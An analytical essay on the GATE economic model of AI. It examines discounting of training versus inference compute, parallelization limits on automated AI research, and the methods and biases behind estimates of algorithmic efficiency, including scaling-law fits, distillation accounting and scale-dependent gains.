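The plain total is even further from the cost when prices fall. Hardware efficiency in GATE initially grows by 27.5% a year, so the same operations cost about 22% less each year. At that rate, X costs 177 and Y costs 198, even at zero interest. Without interest, X is cheaper than Y if prices fall by a little over 7% a year or more.

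If one counts in eFLOP, better algorithms also lower the price of later compute. With GATE's starting rate of 70% a year for software, X costs about 125 and Y about 173. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That rate would make later inference almost free, but part of the fall comes from new training that someone has to pay for, for instance when developers train small models to imitate large ones.

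Falling inference costs weaken Ord's point that inference is a lasting burden. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the task would cost $500 two years later. A developer who expects such a decline should train less now and plan to use more inference later, even if this takes more operations in total.

Compute prices may not fall. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, which could raise the rent on existing chips. If the price of compute rose at exactly the interest rate, the plain total would rank X and Y correctly, and Y would be cheaper.

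Epoch AI finds the best split between training and inference by minimising a simple sum of their FLOP, although it mentions that discounting and cheaper hardware would change the calculation. At c = 1, it recommends equal FLOP for each. With discounting, the same calculation gives equal spending on each. If hardware prices fall at GATE's starting rate and interest is 5%, one unit of compute a year for five years costs about as much in today's money as 2.3 units bought today, instead of 5. With equal spending, the model then uses more than twice as many FLOP for inference over its life as for training.

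GATE's running total of training compute also adds up operations from different years, but here that isn't a problem, because a model's ability doesn't depend on when the chips ran them. The dates matter only when someone uses the total to compare costs or values.

### Does twice the inference do twice the work?

GATE makes the number of digital workers on a task proportional to inference compute, and the formula I × T^c assumes the same about output. For much ordinary work this is reasonable. A translation service can double its output by running twice as many copies of its model, because the copies work on separate documents and never need to communicate. (Chips limited by memory complicate the relation between FLOP and tokens, but twice as many identical chips can still run twice as many copies.)

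Research is different because its results are non-rival, the same property that makes training so valuable. If two teams design the same algorithm, the second copy is worth almost nothing, since everybody can already use the first.

Growth models usually represent duplication by raising research effort to a power λ between 0 and 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this form. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress twice as fast, and a million times the effort makes it a thousand times as fast.

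Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that under this formula progress can be as fast as one likes if there are enough researchers. He asks the reader to imagine a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the staff, its productivity won't double within ten minutes, because somebody has to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He proposes a ceiling:

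effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input) and (parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology is whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. More inference compute adds to research up to the ceiling, but beyond that it adds nothing until the technology improves.

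Part of the difficulty is that each calculation in a training run depends on the ones before it. More chips can run more experiments in parallel, but they can't do these sequential steps all at once. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that whole classes of problem, including mathematical reasoning and simulations of physical systems, also require steps that must be done in order.

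Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose 5% of a project has to happen in sequence and copies can share the rest perfectly. Going from 10 copies to 20 makes the project about 1.5 times as fast. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 makes it only 1% faster, and no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one copy. The owner of 2,000 copies would do better to run many projects at once, if there are enough separate projects worth doing.

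Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work, which is hard for copies of one model because they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In other ways AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything another copy knows. He expects this easier coordination to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once, when AI takes over research.

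The number of copies could soon be large enough for the ceiling to matter. Another estimate summarised by Epoch AI suggests that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. If 1% of them worked on AI research, that would be 330,000 to 1.7 million researchers.

Trammell assumes that, without a ceiling, progress would accelerate without limit once AI does all AI research, and distinguishes three outcomes depending on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research input, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but not indefinitely.

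This problem affects GATE less than it affects models in which AI copies do the research, because GATE's research equations use spending in dollars, with steeply diminishing returns. But the equations contain no ceiling, and GATE's documentation acknowledges that effective compute does not distinguish serial from parallel work.

How much extra copies help also depends on how good the model is. If research effort is modeled as a single total, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this as implausible and replaces the total with a range of research tasks, some of which a weaker model can't do, however many copies are run. GATE's limit on extra inference has the same effect in the wider economy.

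Nobody has measured the ceiling on parallel research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, past growth contains little evidence about the ceiling. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of adding agents from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research goes on.

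## How algorithmic efficiency is estimated

GATE's algorithmic efficiency factor grows by 70% a year at the start of the model's default run. Researchers have to estimate this factor because chip data sheets don't list it.

In 2020, OpenAI compared adjusting compute for algorithmic progress to adjusting dollars for inflation. A given amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Researchers can similarly measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how many operations it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

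### Fixed scores

The simplest method is to choose a score and track how much training compute developers need to reach it over time. OpenAI chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In 2019, EfficientNet matched it with 44 times less training compute. This is an average efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year, the same as GATE's starting rate.

Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. The Transformer, the design most language models now use, translated English into French better than a system from three years earlier while using 61 times less compute, a gain of 3.9× a year. OpenAI also retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 three months after the original, using a fifth of the compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would improve 625×.

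Short intervals and small samples regularly produce rates that nobody believes, such as 625× a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, found estimates of 30,000× a year and even 5¹²× (about 240 million). He discards these and looks at the middle of the range, though he admits that they weaken his trust in the method.

Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score also misses gains from new capabilities. OpenAI points out that a breakthrough may reduce the compute a task requires from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one. This saving never appears in the data because nobody had used the earlier amount. Price statisticians have the same problem with smartphones, which had no 1990 price to compare with later prices.

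OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a classifier at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold over five years, or about 1.8× a year. For this one task, the compute needed for training fell at nearly the same rate, which supports GATE's use of a single software factor for both training and inference.

### A scaling law that moves with time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a statistical fit, which can draw on models that never reached the same score. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss, L, from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

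L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor on the loss, and the other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. Ho and colleagues then supposed that better algorithms act like a bigger model and more data. In year Y, a model behaves as if it had

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) weights and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀)) tokens,

where Y₀ is a reference year and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. With N and D fixed, it grows by a factor of e^(g_N + g_D) each year. If effective model size doubled every 12 months and effective data every 28, for instance, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, because 1/12 + 1/28 = 1/8.4.

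The 8.4-month doubling time is the paper's main result, but the split between model size and data in this example is invented. That doubling time means growth of about 2.7× a year, which people often round to 3×. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

To get this number, the fit first estimates how much lower the loss is in later years for models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. It then converts that improvement into the extra size or data that an older method would have needed, which magnifies estimation errors. Suppose the part of the loss due to model size falls by 5% a year at a fixed N. To achieve the same reduction, an older model would have to be 1.67 times as large if α is 0.1, or 1.9 times as large if α is 0.08.

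Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula on 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version predicted the performance of models left out of the fit with an R² of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Some versions in which algorithms change the exponents did nearly as well, so the data only weakly support treating progress as a simple multiplier. They found that growth in physical compute improved performance more than algorithmic progress did.

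### Differences between laboratories

The formula gives every model from the same year the same algorithmic efficiency, whoever trained it. Parker Whitfill objected to this assumption in another of Ho's papers. Some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and the better-funded ones probably have the best.

To see what can go wrong, suppose laboratory B's algorithms are always three times as efficient as laboratory A's, and both improve by a factor of three each year. The table shows the compute each needs to reach a fixed score.

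| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A | 90 | 30 |
| Laboratory B | 30 | 10 |

The true rate is 3× a year, but a researcher who has data only on A's model from year 0 and B's model from year 1 would find 9×. A researcher who has data only on B's model from year 0 and A's model from year 1 would find no progress.

A larger sample doesn't solve this if better-funded laboratories also have better algorithms. Suppose a rich laboratory uses ten times as much compute as a poor one and its model scores 20 points higher, with 10 points coming from compute and 10 from better algorithms. A fit that ignores the difference in algorithms attributes all 20 points to compute. If scores at a fixed amount of compute rise by 10 points a year, the fit equates this to a 3.2× increase in compute (half of a tenfold increase on a log scale), when the correct figure is 10×. The error goes the other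 way if the laboratories with the best algorithms also release many small models. High scores then appear at low compute, so the fit underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the increase in compute that would match each year's improvement.

Whitfill concluded that the bias could go in either direction, and that growth could be up to nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

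Researchers can avoid this problem by training all the models themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable and gives a combined gain of 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year.

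Whitfill's objection doesn't apply to this experiment, but its scale of 10¹⁹ FLOP is only a five-millionth of the compute used in the largest training run at the start of 2025. Patel and Han suspect that better text matters less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think that research on model design has mainly made huge training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured by savings at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used other experiments to estimate that efficiency grew 2.23× a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, but Ho notes that it extrapolated from runs no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

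AI companies could estimate algorithmic efficiency better from their own records. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how they do this and illustrates it with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It then uses the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms to calculate that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the model's performance, so a year of progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. This method compares a company's algorithms only with its own earlier ones, and at full scale. Davidson suspects that rumours of 10× yearly gains come from such calculations, and he wants companies to publish the data.

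| Estimate | Method | Equal performance means | Compute saved per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Fixed score | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical fit | Equal loss on standard texts | 2.7× (95% interval 1.8× to 5.3×) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated | Equal loss | 2.2× |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Experiments | Equal average on ten easy benchmarks | 1.9× |
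| Ho, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | Equal capability, including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

Another paper by Ho and other co-authors, from 2025, estimated the rate at about 6×. The error bars in the pre-training studies Ho collected for his 2026 review ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own estimate of 10× is higher than most because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a reasoning model or an assistant. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his estimate might change from one day to the next.

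These estimates differ enough to matter in a growth model. Over three years, 1.7× a year compounds to about 5×, 2.7× to 20× and 10× to 1,000×. Going from 5× to 1,000× would raise automation by about 35 percentage points on the rising part of GATE's default automation curve, and would make the digital workforce 200 times as large on tasks AI can already do. But it would be a mistake to use Ho's 10× for inference, because reasoning models owe part of their gains to longer answers, which use more compute per task.

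### What counts as equal performance

The table also mixes several definitions of performance. A debate between AI companies in late 2026 showed how much the definition matters. It began when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that companies compare their models by how well they predict text. Pachocki believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

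His measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in a scaling law. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports results of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model, which means the models typically gave the correct next token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively.

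The AI evaluation group METR analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency grew seven times as fast. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and without FLOP it can't give an efficiency rate. Suppose that OpenAI's physical training compute grew tenfold in a year while log-perplexity fell by 0.156. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers log-perplexity by 0.1 with the older algorithms, the fall was worth 36 times as much compute, of which algorithms contributed a factor of 3.6. If a tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.05, the fall was worth about 1,300 times as much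 compute, and algorithms contributed a factor of 130. (All of these numbers except 0.156 are invented.)

The timing of efficiency gains is also uncertain. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then combined the research accumulated over that period with larger training runs in one model around March 2026. If so, a yearly rate calculated from released models is too low before that date and too high after it, because release dates reflect when OpenAI used its discoveries, not when it made them. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a sudden sevenfold acceleration in research.

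Loss per token also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 90, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better per token. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

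Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of what has improved. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The difference is small because OpenAI was improving its models in other ways. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them through reinforcement learning and other post-training, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged.

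The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, does reflect gains from the second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. This 22-point gain is about 16 months of progress at the trend of 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI had estimated for the best models. If loss were the measure, o3 would count as a decline in algorithmic efficiency, because OpenAI used more training compute without reducing the loss.

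Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. It predicts the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) from each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would not show up in the loss. The result was similar for code and web text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its chart.

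Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objected to basing a limit on AI development on it, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the argument, a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Algorithmic efficiency defined by loss would then stagnate while models kept getting better.

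In 2026 the measures disagreed in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found a break in the trend of OpenAI's log-perplexity, with much faster progress in early 2026, but no break in the ECI or a second combined index. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

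A combined benchmark index is closer than loss to what matters in a growth model, since GATE uses training compute to predict which tasks AI can do, and nobody pays for low loss itself. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. But developers can train specifically for the benchmarks in an index, which would make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use, though Ho thinks this bias is modest. Someone also has to choose the benchmarks, without the purchase data that statisticians use to choose the basket of goods for a price index. Converting index points into FLOP then requires another fitted curve.

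### Better data

Ho doubts that algorithms alone can explain the fastest estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but it is hard to believe that those differences produced that large a gain. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which is consistent with Patel and Han's experiment.

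Patel and Han's 2019 training text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers could start from copies of the whole public web and train a separate model to pick out the text most likely to improve performance. Patel and Han couldn't use loss to compare models trained on such different material, because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on. They used benchmark scores instead and, because these are noisier, repeated their training runs.

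Whether gains come from data or from algorithms matters economically, because an algorithm can spread through a published paper, while good data often takes a lot of paid work. Ho mentions that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Part of the algorithmic improvement measured in effective compute is therefore a stock of data, which companies build up by investing, as they do with chips.

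### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Some training data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model from Google, and took 3% of the compute to train. In a dataset of models and their training compute, this looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

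But training DistilBERT required BERT as a teacher. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3, a developer starting from nothing would need 103 units, slightly more than for the teacher alone. The usual figure shows a 33-fold gain only because it leaves out the teacher's compute. One could add that compute back, as Robinson added up the labour that had gone into a machine. If several students are trained from the same teacher, though, each student's total should presumably include only part of the teacher's compute.

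| Students sharing the teacher | Compute per student, with an equal share of the teacher's | Apparent gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 103 | 0.97× |
| 2 | 53 | 1.9× |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 4 | 25× |
| Teacher left out | 3 | 33× |

The student model is the same in every row, but its efficiency depends on how many other students there are, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

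Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students is also only one of many possible rules. Suppose the teacher took 100 units of compute to train, and students A and B both match it and take 3 and 12 units. Equal shares bring A's total to 53 units and B's to 62. Shares in proportion to each student's own compute bring the totals to 23 and 92. Assigning all of the teacher's compute to the first student, A, brings them to 103 and 12. A's apparent gain over the teacher is 1.9×, 4.3× or 0.97×, depending on the rule.

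Each of these rules accounts for all 115 units, and no technical fact favours one over the others, because both students use the whole teacher without using it up. Farmers face the same problem when they divide the cost of feeding a sheep between its wool and its meat. They can divide it according to what each product sells for, and a developer could do the same with students, but only if the students have prices.

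A model of the whole economy doesn't have to divide compute among AI models. It can count all 115 units, as GATE does in principle by treating the world's training as a single run. But combining this total with an efficiency rate estimated from individual AI models can count the teacher's compute twice, once as physical compute and again in the multiplier. With one teacher and one student, the total is 103 units of physical compute. Multiplying it by the student's apparent gain of 33 gives about 3,400 units of effective compute, although the old method could have produced a model at least as good as the student with 100.

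Synthetic data (training text written by a model) and models that select training text create the same problem. Estimates also usually leave out trial runs. OpenAI warned in 2020 that automated searches for a better design widen the gap between the compute used in the final training run and the total compute used in development.

Distillation can't explain all of the measured progress. Ho points out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast rates. But distillation affects which rates suit a growth model. A student model needs an existing teacher model, so distillation mostly reduces the compute needed to catch up with the best models, not to surpass them. The fixed-score method measures the compute needed to catch up, since it starts measuring only after a model has reached the score. In GATE, automation spreads when AI learns to do tasks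 that no earlier model could do. Davidson's comparison of a company's newest model with its own earlier scaling curve fits GATE much better, provided the company also counts the compute it used for teacher models and data.

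## Whether algorithmic progress can be expressed as a single multiplier

GATE calculates effective compute by multiplying physical compute by a single number, S. This assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a large one. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of training compute, a new algorithm would shift the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. If the new curve is steeper, the saving depends on the size of the run, and S has no single value even when comparing two known algorithms on one test.

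### The gain function

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats this gain as a function f(C), where C is the physical training compute used by the old method. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). The gain is a single multiplier only if f(C) is the same for every C.

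A scaling law shows when that case holds. Suppose the reducible error, meaning the part of the loss above its floor, is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one. A larger exponent means that error falls faster as compute grows. If the new method needs C′ operations to match the old one, then

A × C^(−a) = B × C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the gain:

f(C) = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

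The gain is constant only if a = b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.0625, the exponent on C is 0.2, so 100,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. The table uses these exponents and assumes a gain of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method, for equal performance | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 20 |
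| 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 200 |

A researcher who tested the new method on the smallest runs would reject it, because at that scale it needs five times as much compute as the old one. Researchers who tested it at 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP would correctly report twofold and twentyfold gains, respectively.

When the exponents are unequal, the effective compute of separate runs also doesn't add up to that of a single run with the same total physical compute. Between the second and third rows, the new method's compute rises 10,000-fold while the old method's rises 100,000-fold. With the old method as the reference, effective compute is therefore proportional to physical compute raised to the power b/a, or 1.25. One run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP counts as 10²⁵ eFLOP. If five laboratories each do a separate run a fifth that size, the total is only about 6.7 × 10²⁴ eFLOP, although the chips, the algorithm and the total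 number of operations are the same.

How many eFLOP an operation is worth depends on the size of the run it belongs to. Fisher's conditions for adding up capital allow each firm its own weight, provided the weight is constant, but here it rises with the amount of compute the firm uses.

### Experiments with small models

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real innovations behave like this. They first took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. No single change reduced it by as much as a factor of two.

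Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from separate algorithmic changes didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes since 2017 predicted a compute saving of 3.55×, but the measured saving was 1.33×. For the modern Transformer compared with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the Transformer, the predicted saving was 21.7× and the actual saving was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The result might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributed. Multiplying gains from separate studies therefore can't give S.

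They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components, and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5. A single multiplier therefore describes the later changes they tested fairly well, but it describes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers poorly.

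In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in another set of small models. Combining the techniques they expected to help at every scale saved up to 3.5× in compute. Techniques they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on bigger ones.

The gain need not follow a power law. A developer with a larger budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, which became known as the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching from the first rule to the second. The gain is about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1× at 10¹⁸, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and more than 40× at 10²⁵, so it shrinks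 before it grows.

Extrapolating these results to a typical large training run of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of about 3,360× over an LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributes 352×, the new division of the compute budget 3.7×, and everything else about 2.6×. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes together might give a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain expected from Moore's law over ten years.

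A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year, slightly less than the 2.23× in an earlier version of the paper. The 3,360× total is also below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' statistical fit implies for the same period. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or an error in the exponents could explain the difference between the two totals.

The exponents are especially uncertain because the experiments were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million weights, and all the final runs together took three days on eight chips. If the true gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTM may also have been tuned less carefully, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost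 none on scaling LSTMs. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 3,360×.

The experiments also left out training data, the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's study. Gains from data could instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering training text helps small runs but hurts with enough compute. The gain function for filtering would start above 1 and fall below it.

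### The choice of reference

When the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, its growth rate depends on the algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. Each model uses the same method as the last but more compute. Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. The 63% growth comes entirely from larger runs.

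A growth rate of zero against ordinary Transformers is probably too low for real mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two studies that put their gain over ordinary Transformers at 7× for runs of 10²² FLOP and 20× for runs of 10²⁰, and both found that the gain rises with compute. This makes the growth rate positive, but it would still differ from the rate against LSTMs.

Price statisticians face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose bread and phone calls each cost 1 in the first year, and then bread doubles in price while calls fall by half. The price of a basket of nine loaves and one call rises 85%, from 10 to 18.5, while the price of a basket of five loaves and five calls rises 25%, from 10 to 12.5. If people bought the first basket in the earlier year and the second in the later one, the measured rate of inflation depends on which year is chosen as the base, and both rates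 are valid.

For algorithms, the level of performance takes the place of the basket in a price index. People actually bought both baskets, but one side of the algorithmic comparison is extrapolated. Using the 3,360× estimate, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 Transformer, and nobody has trained an LSTM at anything near that scale.

The multiplier also depends on the text used to test the models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports how much less compute Magic's recipe needs to predict text as well as other companies' models. It measures loss per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenizers.

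| Compared with | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

Magic's advantage over DeepSeek's model is almost identical to its advantage over Nvidia's on code, but more than eight times as large on mathematics. Nvidia may have used more mathematical text in training, which would make its recipe efficient at mathematics in particular, and a single S can't represent that.

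Even the ranking of two methods can change with the compute budget. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to help judge the model's attempts, while GRPO does not. With small compute budgets, the critic could save enough attempts to offset the compute it used. With large ones, GRPO could match PPO using less compute. The ranking of machines A and B also reversed, when the rate of profit rose, but this reversal doesn't involve prices, so it doesn't undermine counting FLOP. It does mean that neither method is more efficient in general.

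### Repairing the multiplier

A modeller could estimate S at the scale of the largest training runs alone. This scale suits GATE's automation curve, because training compute at the frontier determines which tasks AI can do. Physical compute times S will then track past performance well, but it will be misleading when the model is used to study a different path for compute. In GATE, S depends on software research and not on the size of training runs, so a planner who stopped expanding the chip stock but kept paying researchers would still get the full growth in S, even if much of the past growth in S came from larger runs.

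Another option is to compare each year's algorithms only with the previous year's and multiply the results, as statisticians do when they link price indices. Davidson's comparison of a company's new model with its own recent scaling curve provides multipliers of this kind. The result no longer depends on a distant reference algorithm, and if developers keep their old methods for a year, that year's multiplier is 1, however much compute they add.

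A chain, though, depends on history. Suppose two companies adopt the new method from the first table, one when its training runs take 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the other when they take 5 × 10²³. The first records a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 20. Later both train identical models on identical chips, but the second company's chain shows ten times as much effective compute. Just as Champernowne's chain index of capital required the rate of profit at each link, this one requires the size of the training run at each change of method, and even then it can give different totals for equal stocks.

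The most accurate fix is to replace S with a function of compute. In the worked example, effective compute becomes a constant times C^1.25 and predicts performance exactly. But it is no longer a unit, because converting operations into effective compute requires knowing how they are grouped into runs. Each innovation also needs its own function, as does each combination of innovations, since the gains don't multiply. These functions are hard to estimate from existing models. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the fixed-score studies have too little good data to detect a change of slope reliably, and that most statistical fits assume the slope doesn't change.

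Sometimes no function can express the gain from a new method. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's performance, no amount of compute can close the gap, and the gain is undefined. This applies to much of the benefit of research on model design if Patel and Han are right that such research has mainly made huge training runs possible.

### What GATE's single index leaves out

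The *GATE* paper acknowledges that reducing algorithmic progress to one dimension ignores how improvements vary with scale. It also acknowledges that a single index does not distinguish lowering the cost of tasks AI can already do from making new tasks possible. For example, a technique may make a model cheaper to run without automating anything new, while a new architecture may make new tasks possible but save little on old ones. Either change raises the index, S, which GATE applies to both training and inference.

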